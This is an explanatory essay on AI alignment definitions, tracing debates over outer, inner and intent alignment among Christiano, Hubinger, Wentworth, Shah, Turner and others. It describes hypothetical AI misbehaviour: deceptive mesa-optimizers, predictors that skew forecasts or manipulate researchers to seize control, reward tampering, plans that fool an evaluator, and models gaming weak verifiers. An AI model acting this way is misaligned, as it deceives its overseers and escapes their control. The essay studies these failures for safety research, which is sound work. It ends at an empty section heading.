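# What outer alignment means: optimal policies, training distributions, intent alignment and low-stakes alignment

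## What do outer alignment and intent alignment each describe?

In AI safety research, outer alignment is the match between the objective on which engineers train a machine-learning system and what they want that system to do. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors introduced the term in 2019, along with inner alignment, the match between the training objective and what the trained system ends up pursuing. A year earlier, Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI, had proposed that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. This definition, which doesn't mention a training objective, is now called intent alignment.

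Researchers agree on the rough idea of outer alignment but disagree on what makes an objective outer aligned. This matters in practice because anyone looking for a better training objective needs to know when they have found one, and the same objective can be outer aligned under one definition but not another.

### Objectives and the systems they produce

Engineers building a spam filter might gather a few million old messages that users have sorted into spam or ordinary mail. They define a loss function, a number that goes up whenever the filter disagrees with the user, and a learning algorithm adjusts the filter's internal settings to bring that number down. The loss function is the filter's *objective*. For systems that play games or steer robots, the objective is more often a reward function, which the algorithm pushes up. Training yields a *policy*, a rule that maps each input to an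 output, such as a message to "inbox" or "junk". The old messages, with the frequency of each kind, form the *training distribution*, and the messages that arrive once people use the filter form the *deployment distribution*. When spammers adopt a new tactic, the deployment distribution moves away from the training distribution, which engineers call *distributional shift*.

Such a filter can fail because its objective is wrong. For example, the loss function might penalize losing an invoice no more than letting through one advertisement, though users mind losing the invoice far more. The filter can also fail with a correct objective if the rule it learned fits the mail it was trained on but not new mail.

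*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes outer from inner alignment for mesa-optimizers. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on some objective represented inside it. This internal objective results from training and is not written by a programmer. Outer alignment means aligning the specified loss function with the intended goal, and inner alignment means aligning the mesa-optimizer's internal objective with the specified loss function. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger described the intended goal more loosely as "the thing you're trying to get it to do".

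The 2019 paper illustrates inner alignment with a maze. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and in every training maze the doors are red. On those mazes, the reward is indistinguishable from one that gives 1 for reaching something red. In mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors, the agent may still find doors, or it may navigate just as skillfully to the red objects. In the second case, its abilities have generalized under the distributional shift but its objective has not. If the programmers wanted the agent to reach doors, the reward was correct and the failure is one of inner alignment.

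Hubinger and colleagues also define a system's *behavioral objective* as the objective its behavior suggests it is pursuing. In principle, an observer could recover this objective through perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for working backwards from actions to the reward they seem to serve. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, but only the trivial one of acting like a bottle cap.

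The paper is fairly exact about inner alignment, its main subject, but covers outer alignment in much less detail. It describes outer alignment as eliminating the gap between the training objective and the programmers' goal, but leaves open how to measure that gap. For example, it doesn't specify whether the spam filter's loss function must agree with users about every message anyone could write, or only about those it encounters.

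### Trying to do what H wants

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI *A* as aligned with an operator *H* when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Christiano compares such an AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what *H* wants. The assistant might misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, fail to realize that *H* would mind it, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. The assistant would still be aligned, because Christiano uses "aligned" to describe motives. Teaching the assistant more about *H* makes the assistant better, but not more aligned.

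The definition also leaves out the problem of working out what is right, which an aligned AI would try to do but might fail at. It excludes measures that only contain a hostile AI, such as locking it in a secure box, though Christiano's earlier phrase "the control problem" covers them. The definition is hard to apply to the least capable systems. If an assistant cannot recognize *H* or communicate with *H*, it may make no sense to ask whether the two are aligned, and this is presumably true of the spam filter.

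In Christiano's example, *A* goes out to buy apples because it believes *H* likes them, but *H* prefers oranges. Philosophers distinguish two readings of the claim that *A* is trying to do what *H* wants. On the *de re* reading ("about the thing"), the claim is false, because the particular thing *H* wants is oranges and *A* is not trying to get them. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), the claim is true, because *A* is aiming at whatever fits the description "what *H* wants", though it has a false belief about what fits. Christiano intends the de dicto reading, so *A* is aligned. An aligned *A* decides whether to ask *H* first by weighing how much the choice matters, how sure it is and how annoying the question would be, and it can misjudge all of these and still be aligned.

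He granted that the de re reading was defensible, but he liked it less because it includes many problems that he thought were less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

Conversely, an assistant who brings oranges only because the shop pays a commission on them has delivered what *H* wants but is not aligned with *H* in Christiano's sense. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the general point that an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none, so harmful outcomes cannot by themselves establish misalignment. The paper criticizes labeling a system misaligned whenever people dislike the outcome, because the label would then explain every failure and nobody could test it. Christiano's definition avoids this criticism only if there is some way to tell what an AI is trying to do without relying on how things turn out.

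### How much weight "trying" and "wants" can bear

Christiano called his definition of intent alignment "extremely imprecise" and hoped that progress in the field would reveal the more exact concept behind it. He thought it was a mistake to define "trying" by equating an AI's motives with the objective that shaped it in training. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, yet it is wrong to describe a human as having an incentive to maximize reproductive fitness.

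In a 2021 interview, AXRP host Daniel Filan questioned Christiano's use of the word "intent". Filan said it seems to assume that a mind divides into beliefs and desires, as the philosopher David Hume held, whereas a trained neural network appears to be just a lot of numbers. Christiano agreed that "intent" was a shorthand that would probably not fit real systems cleanly. He added that most of his own research aims for something weaker, a system that is not trying to do anything bad, and that a system with no intentions at all would meet that aim.

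Christiano also described optimization in a way that doesn't require finding desires inside the machine. Suppose a computer outputs a single bit, and an observer has no idea whether 0 or 1 is more likely to lead to human extinction. From that observer's point of view, the bit is optimized for extinction if learning that it came out as 1 would make the observer think 1 is the more dangerous value. The observer is unsure which output will appear and which output is harmful, but believes the two are correlated. Under this definition, what an AI is "trying" to do depends on the observer's knowledge as well as on the AI, and Christiano accepted that two people with different knowledge could disagree about what a system is optimizing for and both be right. The definition still suits an engineer who wants to avoid writing an algorithm that looks dangerous given what the engineer knows.

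According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), scientists still largely lack an understanding of what coherent goals, if any, today's frontier systems have, so in practice safety research uses the definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended." Behavior is easier to check than goals, but this definition would arguably count the apple-buyer as misaligned, because its behavior is not what *H* intended.

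Christiano considered the phrase "what *H* wants" even more problematic, and said that clarifying it was part of the alignment problem. In the comments on the post, he explained that he meant some hard-to-define idealization of a person's wants. Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, replied that most readers would take "want" to mean what a person currently thinks they want. Christiano answered that the ordinary English meaning of "want" already includes a little idealization. He gave the example of a helper who doesn't mention a consideration that would have completely changed your mind, and who has therefore made a mistake about what you wanted. He left open how far the idealization goes.

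### Motivation and competence

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a reason to accept so vague a definition in a much-praised comment on the post. People had usually divided the problem of getting AI to do what we want into defining the right behavior and then finding a way to obtain it. Shah called this the definition-optimization decomposition. He read Christiano as proposing a different one, motivation-competence, in which we build an AI that is trying to do what we want and then make it competent enough to succeed.

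Shah's main argument for the change was that it puts the urgent difficulty in one part of the problem, the AI's motivation. A well-motivated AI will still make mistakes, but it is much less likely to cause something like human extinction, whereas under definition-optimization both parts have to go right. A person who sincerely tries to help is also a familiar example of good motivation, while we have no comparable example of someone deriving the optimal behavior for another person's goals. Errors in motivation may also do less harm than errors in the definition. If engineers get the definition slightly wrong and a powerful system optimizes it hard, Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it) suggests that the results can be very bad. A slightly worse motivation might do little damage, though Shah added that this depends heavily on what "slightly worse"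 means.

Shah also saw drawbacks to motivation-competence. It was informal and had little work behind it, while definition-optimization comes with the mathematics of expected utility. Shah suspected that many researchers would also argue that any sufficiently intelligent system behaves like a maximizer of some utility function, so the old problems return, but did not find that argument compelling.

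Dai found the decomposition useful but objected that it treats some problems Dai considered crucial and urgent as matters of competence. These include helping people understand their own values better and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. A well-meaning AI could also do harm itself. It might give people power faster than their moral development can keep up, or sincerely try to help and produce philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai argued that calling only the motivational part "alignment" implies that the rest matters less. Dai preferred a broader usage, associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in which alignment covers whatever it takes for advanced AI to produce good outcomes.

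Christiano conceded that nobody should settle research priorities by choosing a definition, but he still wanted a word for the narrower problem. He thought the broad usage was unworkable because an AI that predicts the world better will tend to produce better outcomes, so ordinary capabilities work would count as alignment research. He put the chance of solidly superhuman AI within 20 subjective years at more than a third, and guessed that misalignment would destroy about 20% of the value of the future in those scenarios. He thought work on how human values change was perhaps ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment. Dai thought the risks from misalignment and from changes in human values were comparable, with each above 20% if superhuman AI came that soon.

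The argument about urgency therefore depends on estimates that neither side could do much to support. Dai's point about scope is harder to dismiss, because an AI that corrupts *H*'s values while sincerely trying to help *H* can be aligned by Christiano's definition. Christiano presented intent alignment as one part of making AI go well, not as a guarantee of good results. His 2019 talk *AI alignment landscape* places it alongside competence and coping with the impacts of AI.

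### A property of an AI and a property of an objective

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, observe that alignment is a relation between two things, and that researchers who seem to disagree about the target often disagree about what they want to align with it. Outer alignment and intent alignment differ in what is being aligned. Intent alignment is a property of an AI, while outer alignment is a property of an objective, which does not try to do anything. The spam filter's loss function can be good or bad, but the filter most likely has no motives. The maze agent that heads for red objects has the wrong aim even though its reward was right. A flawed objective might, with luck, still produce a well-meaning system if training never strongly exploited the flaw.

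But people care about objectives because of the AIs that training on them produces, so a definition of outer alignment has to state how an objective relates to the resulting AI. *Misaligned by Design* (2025), which deals with classifiers such as a model that diagnoses pneumonia, gives the most direct definition. It calls a loss function "externally" aligned if it produces a model that, together with a rule for turning the model's probabilities into a diagnosis, maximizes the human's expected utility. The drawback is that alignment then depends on the whole training process, so the same loss function can be aligned with one learning algorithm but not with another.

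In the interview with Filan, Christiano described outer alignment as the first step of a plan, in which engineers find an objective that captures what humans want "well enough to be getting on with". They then build a system that has internalized that objective. Filan asked whether the objective was for the system to adopt or for ranking systems, and Christiano admitted to equivocating between the two. The objective starts as a ranking of systems by how good it would be to deploy them, and the hope is that the system will use the same ranking, or some reflection of it, to choose its actions. Christiano said that his own research on outer alignment mostly assumes a setting where any small number of decisions matters little. Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) defines outer alignment in terms of the models that perform optimally on the objective.

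## What makes an objective aligned if it is optimized perfectly?

*Risks from Learned Optimization* called for a loss function that matches the programmers' goal but gave no test for whether one does. Hubinger proposed a test in January 2020. He called a loss function *outer aligned at optimum* if all the models with the best possible score on it are at least trying to do what we want.

One way to write this in symbols is to let *X* be the set of inputs and *Y* the set of outputs. A model *M* is then a function from *X* to *Y*, and a loss function *L* gives each model a number *L*(*M*). Let *m* be the lowest number that any model gets. Then *L* is outer aligned at optimum if:

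> for every model *M* with *L*(*M*) = *m*, *M* is trying to do what we want.

The word "every" matters because several models can tie for the best score, and training could produce any of them. Hubinger kept the definition fully general by letting *M* range over all functions from *X* to *Y*, a class he called "obviously too large".

### Why the optimum matters

Hubinger rejected a stricter test, in which the loss function *L* must reproduce the true goal exactly. If *U* measures how well things go by our standards, *L* would have to equal *b* − *aU* for some constants *a* > 0 and *b*, which he thought was probably close to impossible to achieve. Another option is to call a loss function aligned if a particular training method produces an aligned model when using it, as *Misaligned by Design* does for classifiers. Hubinger accepted this where the method is fixed, but he also wanted to judge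 loss functions on their own, because they tend to stay in use longer than training methods. For example, researchers kept training systems to classify images long after they had replaced their original, simple network designs.

Hubinger considers models that reach the best possible score, even though no practical training run produces one, because Goodhart's law becomes a bigger problem as more capable systems push the loss lower. Suppose engineers train a spam filter to minimize the number of messages that users rescue from the junk folder. While the filter is crude, fewer rescues mean better sorting. But the best possible score is zero, and a filter can get it by sending everything to the inbox, including spam. A filter that sorts perfectly also gets zero, but the definition requires every model with the best score to be aligned, so this loss function fails.

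Goodhart's law has four commonly distinguished versions. In the extremal version, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at extreme scores. In the causal version, the two are only correlated, so raising the measure does nothing for the goal. In the regressional version, top scorers tend to owe part of their score to errors in the measure, and in the adversarial version, another agent exploits the measure for its own aims. Hubinger argued that alignment at optimum almost entirely rules out the extremal and causal versions, and that the other two disappear in the limit. Short of the limit, training could still produce a model that pursues a rough proxy for the objective, or one that deceives its trainers. Since every model trained in practice falls short of the limit, alignment at optimum makes an objective safer to optimize strongly but does not make the resulting model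 safe.

Applying the definition requires knowing what the optimum looks like. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a scheme where this is possible, called imitative amplification. A human answers questions with help from a model, the model learns to imitate the answers, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. With unlimited data, model size and training time, the process ends at what Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", which is in effect a massive tree of people consulting one another. Approval-based amplification instead trains the model to give answers that a human consulting the model would approve of. Its optimum is a tree with approval-seeking models between the humans, and people often approve of things for bad reasons. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and nobody knows what perfect play looks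 like or whether it favors the truth. Hubinger thought there was a strong case that HCH is aligned, because it contains only humans, whom we can instruct. A commenter replied that human society also contains only humans, and it frequently does things no single intelligent person would choose.

HCH is also the reason the definition says "trying". Hubinger wanted to count HCH as aligned despite its mistakes, so he needed a notion of alignment that allows them, as Christiano's does. Another commenter asked why the word was needed, since a literally optimal model should succeed at what we want and never make even a harmless mistake. But a model is optimal only with respect to its loss function, and a perfect imitation of fallible people still makes mistakes even though it has the lowest possible imitation loss.

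### Harm outside the scored output

Perhaps no loss function meets the definition. One commenter took any model *M* with the lowest possible loss and imagined a second model *M′* that gives all the same answers but first hacks the operating system, or simulates minds and mistreats them. *M* and *M′* have the same loss because they give the same output for every input. But *M′* is not trying to do what we want, so the loss function is not outer aligned at optimum. The argument applies to every loss function that has a lowest-loss model. The commenter later allowed that it might fail if the loss can depend on something other than the output, such as the model's complexity.

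In answer to a related question, Hubinger said that *X* and *Y* should include every channel through which the model interacts with the world. Hacking the operating system then counts as an output, and *M* and *M′* are different functions. This removes the formal problem but makes the definition very demanding, because *M′* gets a worse score only if the loss function also scores the extra outputs, and most loss functions just compare answers with labels. Hubinger also said that if a model used a security hole to change its own loss, that would be an outer alignment failure, because the ways of hacking a loss function are part of its specification.

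### Perfect prediction

Hubinger judged two proposals that rely on prediction, STEM AI and microscope AI, to be probably outer misaligned. In STEM AI, engineers train a model only on science and engineering problems. In microscope AI, they train a predictive model and study what it has learned instead of letting it act. Hubinger worried about the universal prior, an idealized starting point for prediction that gives some probability to every program that could have generated the data, and more to shorter programs. Some of these programs might simulate worlds whose inhabitants realize that someone outside is relying on their program for predictions. The inhabitants could predict accurately until the stakes were high, then skew the predictions to gain power. Researchers therefore call the prior malign.

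Lukas Finnveden argued in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* that this is an inner alignment problem. Imitating a person requires predicting what they will do, so if reliance on prediction made STEM AI outer misaligned, imitative amplification would be outer misaligned too. But different universal priors give different predictions, and a malign one has to give up some accuracy to gain power. A model that answers every science question correctly can't do this, because any change to its answers would make one of them wrong. The danger is that a model that isn't optimal can do well in training, go undetected, and betray its users later. Shah agreed in a comment on the post, pointing out that prediction from the universal prior is a learning process, while the definition is about the optimum, and that with infinite data the malign programs lose their influence.

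Finnveden's conclusion depends on what counts as optimal prediction. Suppose researchers read the output of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and some string of text would drive them mad and lead them to hand the model control of the world. If optimal performance means the lowest total loss over all of history, the optimal model plausibly writes that string, takes over, and feeds itself easy questions forever. If it means correctly predicting every word the model is asked to predict, the model can't write the string, because that would require a wrong prediction. Both definitions use the same loss function for each word, but the objective is outer aligned only under the second.

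Finnveden preferred the second reading because he thought it describes what ordinary training selects for. For example, suppose predicting a certain label always earns the model a small penalty but then brings ten easy questions. Training pushes the model away from the label each time it picks it, so in the long run the model should learn to avoid the label despite the easy questions. A commenter tentatively agreed for the simplest training algorithm but expected that an outer loop for tuning the training settings could produce the opposite result. Finnveden also accepted that a robot trained by reinforcement learning would have an incentive to control its future tasks.

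Even on the second reading, a model that predicts the future can influence what it predicts. If people act on its forecasts, the forecasts with the lowest loss might be those that lead people to make the world more predictable, and a world without people is very predictable. When several self-fulfilling forecasts tie for the lowest loss, the definition requires every combination of them to be safe. Finnveden therefore left open whether such objectives are outer aligned.

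Shah disliked the definition in general because it is unclear what optimal performance means, and especially which inputs it should be measured on. He added that the literally optimal AI for a loss function like "do the best possible science" would take over the world to get computers, robots and laboratories. Finnveden replied that some narrower systems would have no such incentive if we consider only their normal outputs and ignore side channels.

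A commenter in the same thread objected that this makes the system safe by restricting what it can do, which has little to do with alignment. The commenter asked whether an outer-aligned image classifier would still be outer aligned if engineers swapped the labels for dogs and cats, or labeled humans as gorillas. If it would, the term seems to mean little. If it wouldn't, the original classifier presumably isn't outer aligned either, since someone could improve its categories too. Finnveden would call the badly labeled classifier aligned but less useful, though he had some sympathy for the view that alignment doesn't apply to it. Calling it aligned fits a definition of safety better than it fits "trying to do what we want".

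Another commenter thought Finnveden's claim was technically true but misleading. If an optimal model is one that predicts correctly in deployment, then assuming optimality assumes away the difficulty of predicting an uncertain future from limited data, which the commenter saw as the whole inner alignment problem.

### Turner's objection to capturing what we want

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner (2022) rejected the idea that an objective has to capture what we want. Suppose we want diamonds, and we train an AI to choose plans that get a high score from a simulated expert who estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. If the AI fully adopts this objective, it will aim for high estimates rather than diamonds, so it will look for plans that fool the expert. Turner was 95% confident that such plans exist for any objective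 of this kind, because a superintelligent AI would be searching an enormous range of plans. He pointed out that nobody had found a safe objective even for modest real-world tasks, like making a copy of one strawberry and then doing nothing else.

Tampering makes the difficulty worse. Any real reward is the output of a physical device, and an AI with enough influence over the world can raise that output by modifying the device. The designers could make the device penalize tampering, but an AI that cares about its long-run total or average score would accept a brief penalty in exchange for a high score from then on. Turner concluded that no physically implemented reward is outer aligned if outer alignment requires that only good outcomes produce high reward. His argument is hard to avoid if, as Hubinger holds, the ways of hacking a loss function are part of its specification.

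Turner proposed thinking of a loss function as a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Each reward changes the network a little, and the motives that result from all these changes are what matter. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs first gives it treats for lifting its front paws, although nobody wants a dog that lifts its paws as much as possible. Human values also developed under a reward system in the brain, but people don't value things only as a way to maximize that reward. For example, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not maximizing his reward.

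Some of this criticism applies less to Hubinger's January definition than to his later wording. The January definition covers models that *perform* optimally, whatever their motives. By May 2020, he was describing outer alignment as the question of whether we would like a model that was *trying to optimize* the loss. A perfect imitator of HCH need not be trying to optimize its imitation score, so the diamond argument does not apply to it. The tampering argument still applies to the January definition if the model can influence how its loss is computed.

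Hubinger later wrote that the biggest mistake in the terminology was to assume that engineers would get an aligned model by first finding an aligned loss function and then aiming for a model that optimizes it. He also gave Turner a looser account in private, in which the aim is a model with the goal that the reward *describes*. Under this account, if a trainer rewards an AI for reaching gold coins and the AI comes to care about gold coins, it doesn't matter that a fake video could have fooled the trainer. Turner objected much less to this version, though Hubinger still expected that fooling the trainer would be a problem in practice.

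*What is it to solve the alignment problem* also rejects the standard of building AIs whose values we would be happy to see optimized arbitrarily hard, and aims instead to avoid a takeover by misaligned AI. A reviewer of Turner's essay agreed that loss functions don't directly set a model's aims, but thought this made alignment harder because engineers have even less control over the result. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still lists a mathematically well-defined function that scores outputs, even a slow and impractical one, as one of the things it needs. Turner's argument shows that an objective can be useful without being safe at its optimum, but he had no worked-out method for predicting which motives a given series of rewards will produce.

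### The November 2020 revision

In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger kept the focus on optimal models but replaced "trying to do what we want" with a chain of definitions:

- An agent is *impact aligned* if it does nothing that we would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic.
- An agent is *intent aligned* if the optimal policy for its behavioral objective, the objective that its behavior suggests it is pursuing, is impact aligned.
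- An objective is *outer aligned* if every model that performs optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned.
- An agent is *objective robust* if the optimal policy for its behavioral objective does nothing bad by the standard of the objective used in training.
- An agent is *capability robust* if it performs well on its behavioral objective even on inputs unlike those in training.

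Inner alignment is the counterpart of objective robustness for mesa-optimizers, and concerns the objective represented inside the model. Hubinger then claimed three implications:

1. Inner alignment implies objective robustness.
2. Outer alignment and objective robustness together imply intent alignment.
3. Intent alignment and capability robustness together imply impact alignment.

A maze agent that heads for red objects instead of doors lacks objective robustness, while one that still looks for doors but gets lost in larger mazes lacks capability robustness. If an AI is trained to maximize the number of paperclips, its objective is not outer aligned, however well training works. The implications between these properties hold in only one direction. For example, a model that is not a mesa-optimizer can be intent aligned even though inner alignment does not apply to it.

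Hubinger first defined an intent-aligned agent as one whose behavioral objective is aligned with humans. A commenter asked what it means for an objective to be aligned, and gave the example of a robot whose only objective is to beat you at chess. A weak robot looks for good moves, but a stronger one with the same objective might drug your tea. Hubinger then required the behavioral objective to be outer aligned, but the commenter noticed that this was circular, because outer alignment was itself defined in terms of intent alignment. Hubinger fixed this by defining intent alignment in terms of the optimal policy, so the definitions now rest on a judgment about actions. Under this definition, the weak chess robot is not intent aligned if the best way to win is to drug your tea, even though it will never think of doing so.

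This notion of intent alignment differs from Christiano's in 2018, which concerns what an AI is trying to do. Suppose a well-meaning AI tries to build a safe successor but mistakenly builds a dangerous one. It is aligned by Christiano's definition because its motives are good. To apply Hubinger's definition, we first have to work out the AI's behavioral objective. If that objective is "build a safe successor", the optimal policy succeeds and the AI is intent aligned. Since the AI still caused a disaster, it must have lacked capability robustness, by the third implication.

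One commenter raised a similar case, in which a human researcher unwittingly builds unaligned AI, and could not see how the researcher lacked capability robustness. The researcher might be excellent at the job by any normal standard. The implication holds only if "performs well" means something like "never makes a catastrophic mistake", which is far more than people usually mean by it. The commenter also noted that no agent can do well on all unfamiliar inputs unless those inputs are limited in some way.

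An observer might also fail to recover the right behavioral objective. Someone who saw only that the AI built a dangerous successor might conclude that it meant to. Hubinger suggested imagining perfect inverse reinforcement learning with infinite data, which might reveal that the AI abandons such projects whenever it recognizes the danger. But if it never recognizes this particular danger, its behavior is consistent with both a good aim combined with a failure to recognize the danger and an aim that includes building the dangerous successor. Under Hubinger's definition, the AI is intent aligned on the first interpretation and misaligned on the second, and its behavior may not be enough to determine which is correct.

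## Must the objective be right on the training data or on every input?

Hubinger's November 2020 definition covers models that perform optimally given perfect training and infinite data, but leaves open where the data comes from. For the spam filter, the data could be the training messages, the messages the filter receives later, or every message someone could write. Researchers argued about this in the comments on alignment researcher John Wentworth's 2020 post *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*.

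### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth took outer alignment to mean that the training objective is a good proxy for what we want. When training ends before deployment, he took this to require that every system that does well in the training environment also does well in the deployment environment. Under this definition, we have to judge the objective and the training environment together.

The optimal policy π\* maximizes the expected total reward, E[Σ *r*ₜ], over the training distribution, where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*. Suppose training produces a policy that contains a malicious mesa-optimizer. If that policy is optimal, a policy we don't want gets the highest score, so outer alignment has failed. If it isn't optimal, the learning algorithm failed to find the best policy. Wentworth concluded that when outer alignment holds, inner alignment failures can come only from imperfect optimization.

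He illustrated this with evolution, which "trained" humans for reproductive fitness in an ancestral environment without birth control pills. He called birth control an outer alignment failure because wanting it didn't reduce our ancestors' fitness. Masturbation was always possible and probably wasted a little effort, so a fully optimized human presumably wouldn't do it, and he classed it as an inner alignment failure. By the same argument, a model that gets the best possible training score but behaves well only until deployment is an outer alignment failure.

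Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that this makes almost every failure an outer one, because training environments never match deployment exactly and nobody can simulate every dangerous behavior in advance. He added that in almost all plausible threat scenarios, the AI gains access to capabilities it lacked in training. He preferred what he saw as the conventional usage, in which bad behavior is an outer alignment problem if the training reward function, or a natural generalization of it, would have rewarded it highly. It is an inner alignment problem if a mesa-optimizer deliberately chose it to further its own goals, and otherwise it is a robustness problem.

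Wentworth answered that training and deployment don't have to be identical, as long as the system is robust to the shifts that matter. He also accepted splitting his definition of outer alignment into two conditions. The first, still called outer alignment, is that the reward function would give good policies high reward on the deployment distribution. The second, robustness, is that policies that do well in training also do well in deployment. He still held that outer alignment, robustness and full optimization together give an aligned system, whether or not it contains a mesa-optimizer, and said this argument doesn't depend on what "inner alignment" means.

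The split answers much of Ngo's complaint, since failures under distributional shift no longer have to count as outer alignment failures. But it also means dropping the claim in the post's title for many of the cases that worried Ngo.

### What "infinite data" covers

Hubinger replied that his definition concerns only the objective. He meant the expected reward to cover all data, including deployment data, so the choice of training data makes no difference. He therefore classed all deception as an inner alignment failure, because a deceptive model has to act against its users on some input and so can't be optimal on every input.

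Wentworth doubted that infinite data could make the training distribution irrelevant, because it matters how often each input occurs, not just whether it occurs. Hubinger said that in supervised learning, where each input comes with a correct label, a perfect score requires the right answer on every input, however rare. Wentworth's counterexample was a system that predicts cancer from MRI scans. A scan doesn't contain enough information to settle the diagnosis, so with infinite data, identical scans would appear with different labels. Suppose 60% of the training patients with a certain scan have cancer, but only 30% of such patients do in deployment. If the system has to choose one label, the best choice is "cancer" in training and "no cancer" in deployment. So even with infinite data, the optimal label depends on where the data comes from.

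In a footnote added to *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger explained that a model meets the condition if it has optimal loss on all the data points "that it ever encounters". Ngo pointed out that any model encounters only finitely many inputs, so it could meet the condition by memorizing the answers. He assumed Hubinger meant every input the model *could* encounter. Hubinger kept his wording because Ngo's version was stronger than he needed and relied on a counterfactual that is hard to define.

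Another commenter pressed the objection, arguing that a memorized list of answers always gets a perfect score but doesn't seem to be intent aligned. Hubinger requires *every* optimal model to be intent aligned, so one such list would make an objective fail, and such a list exists for every objective.

The list is harmless in one sense, because it gives the best answer to everything anyone ever asks it. But Hubinger defines intent alignment through the model's behavioral objective, and a finite list of answers fits many objectives that differ on other inputs. He could avoid this problem by counting only actual behavior, though the definition would then depend on everything the model ever does, which nobody can inspect before deploying it.

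For reinforcement learning, Hubinger considered the policy that is optimal in the environment the model experiences, including deployment. He conceded that the original reward function might not be well defined over the whole world, and that the concept of outer alignment starts to break down in such cases.

### Shah's definition and the lava example

Shah proposed judging the objective only on the training distribution. Outer alignment then means that the reward function encourages good behavior on that distribution, and inner alignment, or robustness, means that the learned policy behaves well on the deployment distribution. Under these definitions, inner alignment is all that ultimately matters, and outer alignment is useful only as a way of getting it. He also offered a variant in which outer alignment is good behavior in training, which makes the system useful, and inner alignment is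 non-catastrophic behavior in deployment, which makes it safe.

Hubinger preferred to define inner alignment as good behavior *according to the reward function*. Shah used a gridworld, a simple game on a board of squares, to show why this definition can't be combined with his own definition of outer alignment.

Suppose a robot gets +10 for reaching a flag and −1 for each step. The training maps contain no lava, and the shortest route takes five steps, for a total of 10 − 5 = 5. In deployment, there is a lava square near the route, and crossing it makes the trip seven steps long. We want the robot to stay out of lava, but it has learned to head for lava whenever there is any. Two versions of the reward function differ in whether they give +100 or −100 the first time the robot enters lava.

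On the training maps, the policy earns 5 under either version, which is the best possible score. In deployment, it earns 10 − 7 + 100 = 103 under the first version and 10 − 7 − 100 = −97 under the second, while the safe route still earns 5. The definitions classify the failure as follows:

| Definition | Lava worth +100 | Lava worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Outer | Inner, in his broad sense |
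| Wentworth, original | Outer | Outer |
| Wentworth, after the split | Outer | Robustness |
| Ngo's conventional usage | Outer | Inner if a mesa-optimizer chose the lava, otherwise robustness |
| Shah | Inner | Inner |
| Shah's outer with Hubinger's inner | No failure | Inner |

In the last row, where lava is worth +100, the reward encourages good behavior on every training map, and the robot earns a high reward in deployment by walking into lava. It would therefore count as aligned under the combined definitions. Shah's definition of inner alignment avoids this problem because its standard for deployment behavior is what we want, regardless of the reward assigned to lava.

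Shah's definition also gives the same verdict in both columns. This fits how training works, because the robot never entered lava in training, so changing the lava reward from +100 to −100 would have produced exactly the same policy. A commenter on a later post by Shah argued more generally that a reward the system never received has no causal influence on it, so using that reward to classify its failures is silly. However, the number would matter if engineers later used the same reward function on maps with lava. This is a reason to want Hubinger's stricter test for an objective that people will reuse.

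A stricter version of the training-data reading requires some aligned policy to earn a higher average reward in training than every unaligned policy. Both versions of the lava reward fail this test, because the safe policy and the lava-seeking policy tie at 5. Under this reading, the failure is therefore an outer alignment failure in both columns, as in Wentworth's original account.

*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* includes a definition that falls between the training data and every input. It requires outcomes to be good enough if the actual AI maximized its reward as well as it could. The reward doesn't have to withstand arbitrary optimization, so giving +100 for reaching lava would be acceptable if the robot had no way of reaching any.

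### How easy the training data is to check

Shah thought his definition of outer alignment was easier to check than Hubinger's, because it describes a purely behavioral property and doesn't require an argument about every situation that could arise. He also thought it was closer to what existing methods could guarantee. In a newsletter item posted under *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, he wrote that he didn't follow Hubinger in dividing robustness into capabilities and objectives, because he expected performance to improve smoothly with more computation, data and model capacity, without a clear line between capabilities and objectives.

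Checking the training data still requires some independent way of telling good behavior from bad. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers reinforcement learning in which an imperfect automatic verifier grades the model's answers. It shows that if the verifier is the only source of feedback, engineers can't tell which rewarded answers are correct from the training record, even with all the model's parameters and gradients. They would need to check some of the answers another way.

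Training with an exact check can improve a model's performance beyond the training data. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), 150 training steps with an exact reward raised a model's average score from 0.731 to 0.871 on cases it had never seen. When a weaker verifier checked only whether the features a model cited were sufficient to explain a decision, the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. The weaker verifier's reward was already wrong on the training data, so it fails Shah's test as well as Hubinger's.

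Many systems also have more than one training distribution. *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* describes engineers who have a perfect reward signal that takes too many resources to use directly. They train a reward model to predict it, then train an agent on the predictions. The agent may find situations unlike those the reward model learned from and exploit the reward model's errors there. The objective is then right on the reward model's training data but wrong on the agent's. Shah's test should use the agent's data, because the rewards on that data shape the agent, but nobody knows what the data will be until the agent has started exploring.

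### The pull-request quiz

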